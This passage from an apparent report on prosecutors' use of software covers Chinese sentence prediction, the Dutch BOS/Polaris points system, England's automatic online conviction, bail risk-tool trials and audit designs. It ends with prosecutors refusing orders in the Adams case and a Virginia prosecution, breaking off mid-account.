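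An office could use similar rules for new cases. If it had a published policy against charging adults for small amounts of cannabis, for example, software could list every incoming case that fitted the policy and close each one after a week unless a prosecutor objected. This would be riskier than clearing old convictions, because a new case may involve an unrecorded threat or an injured victim. The office would need to let victims ask for a review, and have a prosecutor read a random sample of the closed cases. But the public could see the rule and vote out the person who made it, which is much harder when the policy is hidden in the weights of a risk score.

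## Proposing sentences and issuing penalties without trial

A prosecutor who charges someone often also proposes a penalty, called a sentence recommendation. The recommendation matters most where suspects usually plead guilty, because a judge who receives an agreed penalty has little reason to work out a different one. In some countries the prosecutor can also issue a penal order, a written penalty imposed without trial that becomes final unless the suspect objects. Software that suggests a penalty at this step can come close to setting the punishment.

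### Bargaining with a predicted sentence

Chinese prosecutors have to recommend a sentence to the judge. They usually do so under plea leniency, a procedure in which suspects who admit the offence and accept the proposed penalty get a lighter one. The court should generally follow the recommendation unless, for example, the plea was involuntary or the penalty is clearly inappropriate. Wu and Lin write in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that 87% of Chinese criminal cases go through this procedure, which is close to the share of suspects in Ying's report.

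According to Guo and Yang, Chinese developers completed an AI-assisted sentencing system in 1993, and a court in Shandong province worked with technology companies on sentencing software in 2006.

Shanghai's System 206 checks evidence and also predicts sentences from past cases. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the system reads old case documents and extracts the sentencing range the law allows, the benchmark or starting point, and the sentence the court announced. It also extracts the circumstances of each case. A model trained on these data can learn how much a particular circumstance raised or lowered past sentences.

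When a prosecutor enters the details of a new case, the software searches a database of millions of cases for similar ones. It considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. If the storeroom suspect paid for the tools and the owner forgave him, his predicted sentence would probably fall. It might rise if he had been out of work since leaving the firm and courts had given unemployed people longer sentences in the past.

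Prosecutors may then show the prediction to the suspect. In Wu and Lin's illustration, a prosecutor says the system predicts three to five years in prison, and offers to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. The suspect would find this offer hard to judge. Most past verdicts followed guilty pleas, so the predicted range may already include the usual discount. If so, three years would be an ordinary result for someone who pleads guilty, and the prosecutor would have conceded very little. An office that uses predictions this way should find out whether the range describes people who pleaded guilty, people who went to trial, or both.

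The prediction also assumes a conviction because the software's training data, like that of Pudong's charging program, left out cases that prosecutors dropped. A suspect who says that the foreman lent him the tools would see a likely prison term on the screen, but no estimate of his chances of avoiding conviction if someone interviewed the foreman. The prosecutor should finish checking the evidence before showing anyone a predicted sentence.

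Prosecutors and judges also use Xiao Baogong, a prediction tool that suggests penalties based on the details of a case and earlier judgments in similar cases. They can ignore its suggestions. The Blavatnik School of Government separately lists "Little Judge Bao", which a district procuratorate in Guangdong province has used since 2022. The two entries may describe the same product, because "Little Judge Bao" is a translation of Xiao Baogong, a name that refers to a medieval official famous for fair judgments. Neither entry gives an accuracy figure.

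### Faster cases or easier cases

The most detailed evidence on System 206 comes from Wu and Lin (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, who studied three ways in which officials use it. They had data from Shanghai's procuratorate, which outsiders rarely get, and also did fieldwork. Their summary of the results gives these figures:

- Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time to complete.
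- Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentence recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, and 65.6% of the others.

Wu and Lin also think the system appears to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentences more consistent. But if prosecutors used the software mainly in easier cases, the two figures could look just as good even if the software had no effect.

Suppose a simple case takes 10 hours and judges accept 80% of the recommendations, while a difficult case takes 20 hours and judges accept 50%. Suppose also that the software changes none of this, and that prosecutors simply use it more often in simple cases:

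| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 86% | 52% |
| Difficult cases | 14% | 48% |
| Average time | 11.4 hours | 14.8 hours |
| Recommendations accepted | 75.8% | 65.6% |

The cases with software take 23% less time, and the acceptance rates match the real ones exactly. The numbers in this example are invented, but the software may well save time in practice, since searching for similar cases by hand is slow. The procuratorate could measure how much time it saves by randomly assigning it to half of its theft cases for a few months.

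A higher acceptance rate would not show that the sentences were better, either. System 206 gives its recommendations to judges as well as prosecutors, and a judge who sees the same prediction as the prosecutor will agree more often, whether or not the prediction suits the case. In Jiangsu province, the High People's Court has software that compares a judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if they differ by more than a fixed amount. A judge there would have a reason to stay close to the prediction even if they had not asked for it.

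As with charge prediction, the results could also be used to train the next version of the software, and Wu and Lin warn that learning from historical data can entrench old biases.

Wu and Lin's fieldwork raised three other concerns. One is anchoring, in which the first number a person sees influences their own judgment. They found that prosecutors who had seen the recommended sentence had great difficulty departing from it, even when the details of the case might justify a different one. Researchers have also measured anchoring in controlled trials.

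Another concern is that prosecutors can avoid blame for a wrong sentence by pointing to the algorithm, the company that built it or the judge who accepted the result. This undermines Chinese reforms meant to hold individual officials responsible for their cases.

Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers have no access to the system, cannot challenge its algorithms, and often do not know that the prosecutor is using it. The companies that supply the technology treat the algorithms as trade secrets. A lawyer who hears a proposed sentence of three to five years therefore cannot check whether someone entered the victim's forgiveness into the system, or whether the cases treated as similar really were.

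Wu and Lin argue that simple changes in procedure could reduce many of these risks. Judges could form a first opinion before they consult the software, and defence lawyers could be given access to it. Prosecutors could likewise record the sentence they would propose before seeing the prediction, following a similar order to California's race-blind review. Before any bargaining, the prosecutor's office could also give the defence the variables it had entered and the list of similar cases. Neither step would require the supplier to reveal its code.

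### Dutch penalties by points

Dutch prosecutors used a system whose calculations anyone could repeat. It combined guidelines called Polaris with a program called BOS, which presented questions and applied the rules. The Dutch prosecution service's directive *Aanwijzing Kader voor Strafvordering* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2013) explains how BOS/Polaris worked from January 2014. The service wanted similar offences to lead to similar penalties, wherever they happened and whoever assessed them.

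The calculation had five steps:

1. **Start with the offence.** The simplest form of each offence had a fixed number of points.
2. **Add points for the circumstances.** These included the value of the goods, the use of a weapon, and any injury to the victim.
3. **Apply percentages.** A randomly chosen victim or a discriminatory element raised the total. Further adjustments covered matters such as attempts and earlier offences.
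4. **Reduce high totals.** The first 180 points counted in full, the next 360 counted half, and any above 540 counted a quarter. This reduction did not apply to serious, economic or environmental offences.
5. **Convert the points.** Each remaining point was worth a fine of €36, two hours of community service or one day in prison. The result was always rounded down.

For most ordinary and traffic offences, the total also determined the kind of penalty and whether a judge would be involved:

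| Points | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | Fine, by penal order |
| Over 20, up to 30 | Fine or community service, by penal order |
| Over 30, up to 90 | Community service, by penal order |
| Over 90, up to 120 | Court; the prosecutor asks for community service |
| Over 120 | Court; the prosecutor asks for prison |

Drink-driving gives a real example. The Staatscourant (2011), the Dutch government gazette, set 10 points for driving a motor vehicle with 235 to 350 micrograms of alcohol per litre of breath. With no other factors, and using the 2014 value of a point, the fine would be:

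10 × €36 = €360

If an earlier offence had added 50%, the driver would have had 15 points and a fine of €540. The rules rounded amounts between €501 and €1,000 down to a multiple of €50, so the driver would have paid €500.

The reduction for high totals only affected more serious cases. A person with 300 points, for example, would have kept the first 180 and half of the other 120, for a total of 240. The prosecutor would then have gone to court and asked for 240 days in prison instead of 300.

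BOS/Polaris was at the *recommend* level. After the calculation, the assessor had to consider whether the result suited the case and could depart from it by giving written reasons. The service planned to use those reasons to improve the guidelines. If a fact was still missing after reasonable efforts to find it, the assessor had to choose the answer that favoured the suspect. A machine-learning model may also have to fill in missing facts, but a suspect would find it much harder to discover how it did so.

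The points left out some important factors. For ordinary offences, they ignored how much the suspect could afford to pay, which the service thought too complex to standardise. An assessor could depart from the guidelines for a suspect with very little money, but only after noticing the problem.

Headquarters could also change penalties across the country by editing the system. In *Beleidsregels OM* (2012), the Openbaar Ministerie announced that, for offences committed from 1 April 2012, it would delete a code that had advised against community service for some assaults, depending on the injury. It published this change, so a lawyer could find it. An office that retrains a prediction model might change thousands of recommendations without being able to list the changes.

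### Why the Dutch loosened the system

The prosecution service abandoned BOS/Polaris in March 2015. The Openbaar Ministerie's *Aanwijzing kader voor strafvordering en OM-afdoeningen* (2015) called it "dated" and replaced it with short guidelines that left prosecutors more room for judgment. The directive explained that crime and public attitudes had changed, victims had a stronger position, and prosecutors had a wider range of penalties, but did not report any mistakes by the software.

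Prosecutors had also begun to decide most cases quickly, usually within seven days of an arrest and sometimes within six hours. They first consulted the victim and organisations such as the probation service, which gave them information that the points did not cover, including how the offence had affected a neighbourhood.

Under the directive that replaced BOS/Polaris, the prosecutor first looks up the national starting point for the offence and then adapts it to the case. In adapting it, the prosecutor can consider the suspect's income, work or studies, advice from probation officers, and local safety priorities. Under BOS/Polaris, local priorities were not an accepted reason for a different penalty. The new directive also dropped the formula for reducing high totals and left prosecutors to prevent unreasonably harsh results themselves.

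Both systems had a calculation followed by a human judgment, and the 2015 change moved more of the decision into the human step. This probably made decisions somewhat less consistent, although consistency had been the main purpose of the points. Winter, Beukers and colleagues (2026), in *Ervaringen van procesdeelnemers met de OM-strafbeschikking*, found from interviews that each office now handles penal orders differently, for example in how often it meets suspects before deciding. Those differences concern procedure more than the size of penalties, and the end of BOS/Polaris may have contributed little to them.

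### Penal orders by letter

A Dutch penal order is a finding of guilt as well as a penalty. Since 2008, prosecutors have gradually gained the power to issue one for minor offences and for crimes with a maximum sentence of six years or less. They can impose a fine or up to 180 hours of community service, among other penalties, but not a prison sentence. A judge considers the case only if the suspect objects or the penalty cannot be enforced.

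Most suspects first learn of the penalty from a letter sent by the CJIB, the government's collection agency, without any contact with a prosecutor about it. Winter and colleagues found that these letters do not fully explain the facts, the offence and the penalty. Suspects do not always understand what they did wrong, which makes it hard for them to decide whether to object. Their lawyers want more explanation, although some accept that it would slow the procedure.

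If Dutch prosecutors treated the storeroom case as simple theft, the suspect could receive such a letter. His explanation about the foreman would be in the police interview, but he could not tell from the letter whether anyone had considered it. If he ignored or misunderstood the letter, the finding of guilt would become final.

The Procurator General at the Dutch Supreme Court, who supervises the prosecution service, examined 1,400 penal order files for a report in 2022. Frielink, Bakker and Kirkels-Vrijman (2026), in *Wordt vervolgd*, summarise what the Procurator General found. The orders mostly met the legal requirements, but some had serious faults:

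- Descriptions of what the suspect had done, or of the offence it amounted to, were defective.
- In certain cases, the finding of guilt was inadequate.
- The service often failed to translate the important parts, as the law requires.
- Some penalties in fast-track cases were unlawful.

Prosecutors could correct some of these problems through training and better records. But the service said that improving the descriptions of offences required extensive changes to its case-management software, GPS. In July 2024, its leaders decided to wait for a new system called Emma, which they expect to introduce in 2027. Suspects may therefore still be getting defective descriptions five years after the report.

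The software limits prosecutors in other ways. The law allows them to include the confiscation of criminal profits in a penal order, but Winter and colleagues found that the computer system cannot process the confiscation, so a program with no power to decide anything has in effect removed a lawful option. An office that buys case-management software should check that it can record every outcome the law allows, including every kind of declination.

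The service is using penal orders more. In February 2025, it announced that it would issue them in many cases that it used to take to court, starting with simple theft. In *OM wijzigt beleid strafbeschikking*, Bloos and Tomassen (2025) attribute this to a shortage of prison cells and court time, and note that several sides criticized the plan. The change could affect many cases, since the Openbaar Ministerie says that its district offices handled 139,500 criminal cases in 2024. Some prosecutors told Winter and colleagues that they increasingly start from a penal order and look for reasons to do something else.

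Dutch law still requires a prosecutor or an authorised member of staff to establish guilt, so issuing penalties in bulk is not the same as automating them. A penal order takes effect unless the suspect objects, while at the *default* level of delegation the software's decision takes effect unless an official stops it. The two arrangements could easily combine. If software proposed the penalty and staff approved hundreds a day without reading the files, the suspect's objection would be the first real check.

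### An English conviction without a magistrate

England and Wales have gone further on paper. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created an "automatic online conviction" for minor offences that cannot lead to prison. The defendant must be an adult or a company. It would work like this:

1. A prosecutor charges the defendant in writing and sends the required documents.
2. The defendant receives an online offer to plead guilty and accept a standard fine.
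3. If the defendant accepts, the acceptance itself produces the conviction, and no magistrate looks at the case.
4. The defendant gets an electronic notice and has 28 days to pay.

Regulations fix the fine for each offence. The prosecutor sets the costs and any compensation, up to a maximum. A magistrates' court can later cancel a conviction or change a penalty that it finds unjust. A magistrate sitting alone can cancel a conviction, but must pass the case to a larger panel if they want to refuse.

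This part of the Act is in force, but prosecutors cannot use it. *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought it into effect in November 2023. Prosecutors can offer the procedure only for offences specified in further regulations. The government withdrew its draft of those regulations on 23 January 2024, seven weeks after presenting it, and UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* lists the draft as unable to become law. No replacement appears to have followed.

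The draft named three offences: travelling by train without a valid ticket, doing the same on a tram, and fishing with a rod without a licence. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* says these offences were simple and common, with enough past sentences to set a standard penalty with confidence. The ministry planned to review the procedure within two years, with a view to adding more offences.

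It described the procedure as "entirely automated", but had earlier promised that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", as Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'* reports. Both statements are defensible. Ministers and Parliament would have chosen the fine in advance, and the software would only have applied it. But no person would have considered whether it suited the defendant. A standard amount takes no account of income, so a fine that is trivial for one passenger could equal what another spends on food in a week.

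The ministry answered that the process was voluntary. Defendants who wanted to offer mitigating circumstances could choose a magistrate instead, and those who accepted online would have a short cooling-off period to change their minds. In a 2016 consultation, most respondents supported the idea, but 20% opposed it, some because no judge would be involved. Their concern is reasonable, since people may plead guilty online to get rid of a problem without realising that they have a defence.

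Even a magistrate may fail to check a case carefully, though. Under the existing single justice procedure, one magistrate decides minor cases on paper. Train companies used it for fare evasion offences that it did not legally cover, and magistrates convicted people anyway. According to a timeline from ORR, the rail regulator, the Chief Magistrate quashed six of these convictions in August 2024, and just over 59,000 more were quashed over the next few months.

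A program that accepted only a fixed list of offences could have rejected all of those cases at the start. But if someone had put the wrong offence on the list, the program would still have convicted all 59,000 people. A lawyer should therefore check the list before the first case and again whenever the law changes.

### Whether fixed rules came first

It is tempting to conclude that full automation has arrived through fixed rules for petty offences, while machine learning has only produced advice. The systems at this step partly support that view:

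| System | How it reaches a penalty | Level of delegation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 206 | Model trained on past verdicts | Recommend | In use |
| Xiao Baogong | Analysis of past judgments | Recommend | In use |
| BOS/Polaris | Published points | Recommend | Abandoned in 2015 |
| Automatic online conviction | Fixed fine | Decide, for the conviction and fine | Authorised but unusable |

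The only system at the *decide* level uses a fixed rule, and it covers offences as minor as fishing without a licence. Fixed rules also had a larger role than prediction in California, where old cannabis convictions were to be cleared unless a prosecutor objected. A standard fine lets a defendant see the exact amount before agreeing to it.

Parliament allowed the English procedure, but no one has been convicted under it. It would automate the magistrate's work more than the prosecutor's, since a prosecutor would still have to bring the charge. None of the four systems decides whether to prosecute.

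The Dutch prosecution service kept a person in charge of BOS/Polaris and later gave that person more freedom, even though the system applied fixed rules to common offences and so should have been a good candidate for full automation. Theft and assault vary too much for a list of points to cover everything that matters. Cases of travelling without a train ticket seem to vary less, which is probably why the English government chose them for automation.

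Even ticket cases can need judgment, because a passenger whose phone dies just before an inspection may have paid for a ticket but be unable to show it. According to ORR's timeline, stories of people facing prosecution for minor or apparently innocent breaches of the rail rules attracted public attention in autumn 2024. A sensible prosecutor would drop some of these cases, but the online procedure would begin only after the charge and offer a choice between paying and going to a magistrate. If the government revives the procedure, someone at the train company should have to read the passenger's explanation before sending the charge.

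## Testing whether the prosecutor still decides

Almost every office that uses software in charging says that a person makes the final decision. A signature proves that someone approved the result, but they might have approved a bad one too. To find out, an office has to know what its prosecutors would have done without the software's advice.

Most of the good evidence on this concerns judges and other court officials. Associated Press (2019) describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The court commissioner called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Few officials say openly that a score determined their decision, and the court's records would show only that the commissioner's decision matched the software's recommendation.

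### The Dane County trial

The county was then testing the assessment, or PSA, with a local formula that used its scores to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the scores and recommendation in a random half of hearings, while nobody in the room saw them in the other half.

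The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, so they could count disagreements even when the official had not seen it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give interim figures, which work out as follows:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Official was more lenient than the recommendation | 195 | 162 |
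| Official was harsher than the recommendation | 89 | 70 |
| All disagreements | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

Officials agreed with about 70% of the software's recommendations without seeing them. Showing them the recommendation reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one hearing in 18. The right-hand column alone doesn't measure this influence, though a critic could use it to say that officials obeyed the software three times out of four, and the county could reply that they overruled it in a quarter of cases.

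The effect was larger among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new offence. Of these, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the scores and 58% when the commissioner did not.

These changes did not improve outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities. Their best guesses are that the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

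Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the PSA recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to officials, because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. So the county would probably have made worse decisions if it had treated each override as a mistake to correct.

### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

A recommendation can matter even when it contains no new information, as bail decisions in Kentucky show. Judges already had access to a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) when they set bail. In June 2011, a state law required them to consider it and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had previously granted such release in only 32%.

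In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 of these decisions and found that the law increased lenient bail by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of that increase came from judges who had not looked at the risk level before. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

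Judges still rejected many recommendations, and the effect faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. The number of people who got out of jail rose by less, since some would have paid bail anyway. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37.

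Judges in Pennsylvania hardly used their sentencing tool, which has calculated each defendant's risk of reconviction since July 2020. After years of public criticism, the state hid the scores from judges. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a background report.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges. Only two regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge to check that it existed. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did were probably more interested in such tools than their colleagues. The state's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

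### Who defers and who ignores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, who often override them and show no sign of over-relying on them. Yet Wu and Lin found that prosecutors in Shanghai had great difficulty departing from a sentence the software had shown them. Both findings could be right, because the officials were under different pressures.

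Studies of automation bias in other fields suggest that workload affects how readily people defer to software, but Kentucky's judges, who decided bail by phone in a few minutes, still rejected many recommendations. Hurried officials may do whatever takes the least effort. In Pennsylvania, following the tool meant ordering a report that could take 60 days or more, while ignoring it took no effort. For a prosecutor with a finished draft charge on the screen, following the software is easier, since approving the draft takes one click and rejecting it means writing another.

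Blame probably matters too. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation protects judges when a decision turns out badly, because they can point to the state's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Prosecutors face the same risk of blame. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal over a low bail that did not match the suspect's risk assessment. An elected prosecutor may therefore find it much harder to reject a software recommendation to charge than one to drop the case.

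Requiring officials to give reasons for departing from the software's recommendation could also make them more likely to follow it, but the effect depends on how much they have to write. In Kentucky, officials only had to say "flight risk" to the court officer on the phone. This requirement did little to stop overrides, and an auditor would have learned almost nothing about why they happened.

### Reviewing a language model's draft

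The reassuring evidence about judges may not apply to charging memos. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out studies of software that writes documents, and a fluent memo gives the reader reasons as well as a result. Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how often prosecutors catch known errors in a language model's charging draft. Pulvino and colleagues tested what the model wrote but didn't test what a prosecutor would have done with it.

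The closest research covers other areas of law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law, including rules that had recently changed. Meta AI gave confident wrong answers 31.7% of the time, Perplexity 15.0% and ChatGPT 6.7%. Meta AI rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average, so a reviewer could not have used that rating to decide which answers to check.

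In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish examiners marked rulings that language models had written for a qualifying exam in public procurement law. They found serious errors of legal logic in professional-sounding prose, and worried that this "deceptive fluency" would mislead inexperienced lawyers. Their concern is plausible, but they did not test it on any lawyers. The models are now more than a year old, and current ones reason better. That could make reviewing harder, because people tend to stop looking for errors they seldom find.

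A planned trial in Brazil, described in *AI-Integrated Tools for Improved Civil Prosecution Outcomes in Trafficking Cases* (Babiarz, Miller and Seiler, 2026), will test whether an AI tool helps federal labour prosecutors pick promising cases and prepare them faster. The main question is whether prosecutions improve, so a positive result might not show whether prosecutors would notice a bad recommendation.

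### An audit in four measurements

An office can run its own test. The figures below are invented for an example office that handles 4,000 cases a year and uses software that recommends whether to charge.

1. **Hide the advice in a random tenth of cases.** The software still makes its recommendation, but the prosecutor never sees it. Say prosecutors disagree with 80 of the 400 hidden recommendations (20%) and with 180 of the 3,600 they see (5%). The software has then removed about 15 points of disagreement, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 19. The office should compare declination rates in the two groups too, which shows directly whether the software leads to more charges.

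2. **Count overrides by offence and direction.** An overall override rate of 5% could combine 1% for drink-driving with 20% for public order offences. The office should count a changed offence or outcome, not a corrected comma, and separate "charge" changed to "drop" from the reverse. It should also compare suspects of different races, because Kentucky's judges rejected lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to research that Pruss cites. Small numbers need care. No overrides in 30 files is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%, while none in 300 suggests a rate below about 1%.

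3. **Record the time spent on each file and which documents the prosecutor opened.** A file of 6,000 words takes 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A prosecutor who approves the draft after two minutes has read at most about a twelfth of it. Long times prove less, since the file may have been open during lunch.

4. **Plant errors.** The office puts altered drafts among the ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewers catch.

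Hiding the recommendation in some cases need not harm those suspects, because they get the same human decision everyone got before the office bought the software. A more serious problem is that prosecutors may carry habits over from one case to the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that seeing a recommendation in one hearing did not affect the decision in the next, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) examines how a trial's design can itself change judges' responses to a tool. If prosecutors have learned to reach the same conclusions as the software, they will agree with it even when they can't see its recommendation, and the audit will underestimate its influence. The office should therefore start hiding some recommendations on the day it installs the software.

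Some disagreement only reflects human inconsistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 21 magistrates who set bail in misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. Magistrates matched their own rulings on similar cases 76% of the time, but matched one another's only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, so the outcome for a suspect like the 24-year-old in the storeroom case could depend heavily on who was on duty.

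An override rate of 20% might therefore mean that prosecutors are using their judgment or that they are erratic. To find out which, a senior prosecutor could reread a sample of overrides without knowing which decision came from the software. When Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of rulings that no simple rule could explain, every one involved a data error, charges from outside the county, or details of the case missing from the database. Good reasons for an override will often appear only in the case papers.

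### Twenty planted errors

Now take a batch of 200 drafts, 20 of which contain a planted error. In one, the summary leaves out the storeroom suspect's claim that the foreman lent him the tools. Another relies on an unlawful search. Others wrongly recommend dropping a case, for instance by omitting a witness, since an office that plants only errors against suspects will learn nothing about bad declinations. Reviewers catch 11 of the 20:

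11 ÷ 20 = 0.55

The catch rate is 55%, but 20 errors is a small sample. The usual measure of its uncertainty, the standard error, is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 33% to 77%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 34% to 74%. The office can conclude that its reviewers miss a substantial share of these errors, but it can't tell whether they catch most of them. To estimate the rate to within about 10 points, it would need about 95 planted errors, which it could spread over a year.

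The result also gives a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. If 5% of the office's 4,000 drafts a year contain a comparable error, reviewers who catch 55% of those 200 errors would miss 90. The Wilson interval for the catch rate gives a range of about 50 to 130 missed errors. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the office should plant copies of mistakes the software has actually made.

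A reviewer who rejected every draft would catch all 20 planted errors, so the office must also count how many of the other 180 drafts reviewers reject. Some of those rejected drafts will turn out to contain real errors that nobody planted.

Prosecutors also miss errors in colleagues' work, so it would be unfair to attribute all nine misses to the software. The office could put the same errors into drafts labelled as a junior lawyer's and compare the catch rates. A clearly lower catch rate for the software's drafts would suggest that reviewers trust the software too much, though a test with 20 errors in each group could detect only a very large difference.

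Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not when. Knowing this may make them read more carefully, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be if the testing stopped. The altered drafts should be copies of closed cases with the names changed, and a coordinator must stop any of them from reaching a court. If four reviewers see five errors each, that is too few to judge any one reviewer reliably, so the results should not go into anyone's appraisal.

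### What the safeguards cost

An office that gets a poor result can try several remedies, but none has good evidence from a trial in which prosecutors used charging software. The first time estimate below comes from California's race-blind reviews, and the rest are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first, then see the advice | Indirect: officials find it hard to depart from a figure they have seen | About 20% more per case |
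| Written reasons | Weak: a few words were enough in Kentucky | 3 minutes each, or 200 hours a year for all 4,000 cases |
| Defence access to the advice | No test of its separate effect | 5 minutes to disclose, plus any dispute |
| Logs | Needed for an audit; no evidence that they improve decisions alone | Almost none per case; about 17 hours to check 50 files at 20 minutes each |

It makes the most sense for the prosecutor to make an initial decision, as in California's blind reviews, before seeing the software's advice. But this removes much of the reason for buying the software, because the prosecutor has to read the file before getting any help. The prosecutor can also still defer to the software when making the second decision, so the office has to keep a record of both.

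If prosecutors had to give written reasons only when they override the software, the requirement would take this office just 10 hours a year at an override rate of 5%. But agreeing would then be the easier option. A fairer rule would require a reason either way, along with one fact from the file that supports it, so that "flight risk" or "agree with draft" would not be enough.

In Dane County, lawyers on both sides saw the PSA scores whenever the commissioner did, and outcomes did not improve. This is weak evidence against giving the defence access, because the trial made no comparison with hearings in which only the commissioner saw the scores. But the defence would usually get access after the charge, and access would not help the victim of a case that the office wrongly dropped.

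Logs can backfire if managers use them to rank staff. Pruss describes earlier fieldwork in which prosecutors, judges and police officers resisted software that could monitor their performance, sometimes by dragging their feet or spoiling the data. A prosecutor who knows that approving a case in two minutes looks bad can leave the file open for twenty minutes.

The office could combine the first safeguard with the audit. In a random tenth of cases, prosecutors would record a decision before seeing the software's advice, then decide again after seeing it. Comparing the two decisions would show how much the advice changes what prosecutors would do without it. If each of those cases takes 20% longer, the office's total review time rises by only about 2%.

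## What happens to refusal when software does the work

An audit can show whether prosecutors still disagree with their software. Prosecutors may also need to refuse a superior's order to bring or drop a case. A refusal has the most effect when the superior cannot easily get the work done another way, but software can now do much of that work.

### The order to drop the Adams case

In September 2024, a federal grand jury charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery, wire fraud and other offences involving travel benefits and campaign contributions from Turkish nationals. The judge's *Opinion and Order* (Ho, 2025) describes how the case ended. On 10 February 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to seek dismissal of the charges. Bove argued that the prosecution had interfered with the 2025 mayoral election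 and left Adams less able to help enforce immigration law. The Justice Department had not assessed the strength of the evidence, and it wanted to remain free to charge Adams again.

Two days later, Sassoon (2025) refused in a letter to the attorney general. She was confident that Adams had committed the crimes and could not in good faith defend either of Bove's reasons to a court. She thought the department would in effect be trading leniency for political help. She quoted Jackson's 1940 speech in the letter.

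On 13 February, Bove accepted Sassoon's resignation, put two of the case's prosecutors on leave and moved the case to Washington. Five lawyers who worked in or oversaw the public corruption section there resigned the same day. Hagan Scotten, one of the New York prosecutors, resigned around 14 February. Michigan Public (2025) reported at least seven resignations in New York and Washington.

Bove then gave the section's remaining lawyers an hour to decide who would file the motion. The Independent, citing Reuters, reports that he threatened to fire them if they didn't, while Ho mentions only the deadline. One lawyer, Edward Sullivan, signed to take the pressure off his colleagues. Bove and another official signed too, and the department filed the motion that evening. Since Bove could apparently have filed it without Sullivan, his search for a career lawyer to sign suggests he wanted the motion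 to look like ordinary work.

That appearance did not last. Talking Points Memo's *Trump DOJ Tries to Bully Its Way* reports that Bove sat alone at the prosecution table and argued the motion himself because the two career employees on the case did not attend.

In April, Ho dismissed the charges permanently, so that the government could not use the threat of new ones to influence the mayor. He called Bove's first reason a pretext and wrote that "Everything here smacks of a bargain", although Adams had sworn that nobody promised him anything else for agreeing to the dismissal. Sassoon had predicted this scepticism, and her letter probably helped by giving the judge a detailed account of the objections. But Adams had also asked for a permanent dismissal, and the department did not oppose it.

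The refusals did not save the prosecution. Ho explained that if one prosecutor wants to drop a case for improper reasons, a judge can deny the request and the department can assign someone else. But a judge cannot force the department to prosecute when the department itself wants to drop the case. Before an indictment, the department would not have needed a judge's permission.

### One prosecutor in Virginia

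In September 2025, President Trump publicly demanded action against two adversaries, the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. That month he also forced out Erik Siebert, the US attorney in eastern Virginia, who had reportedly found too little evidence to charge James. Goudsward (2026), in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*, reports that Siebert's replacement, Lindsey Halligan, was a former personal lawyer to Trump and had never worked as a prosecutor. Working by herself, Halligan secured indictments of Comey for lying to Congress and James for bank fraud. Both deny wrongdoing.

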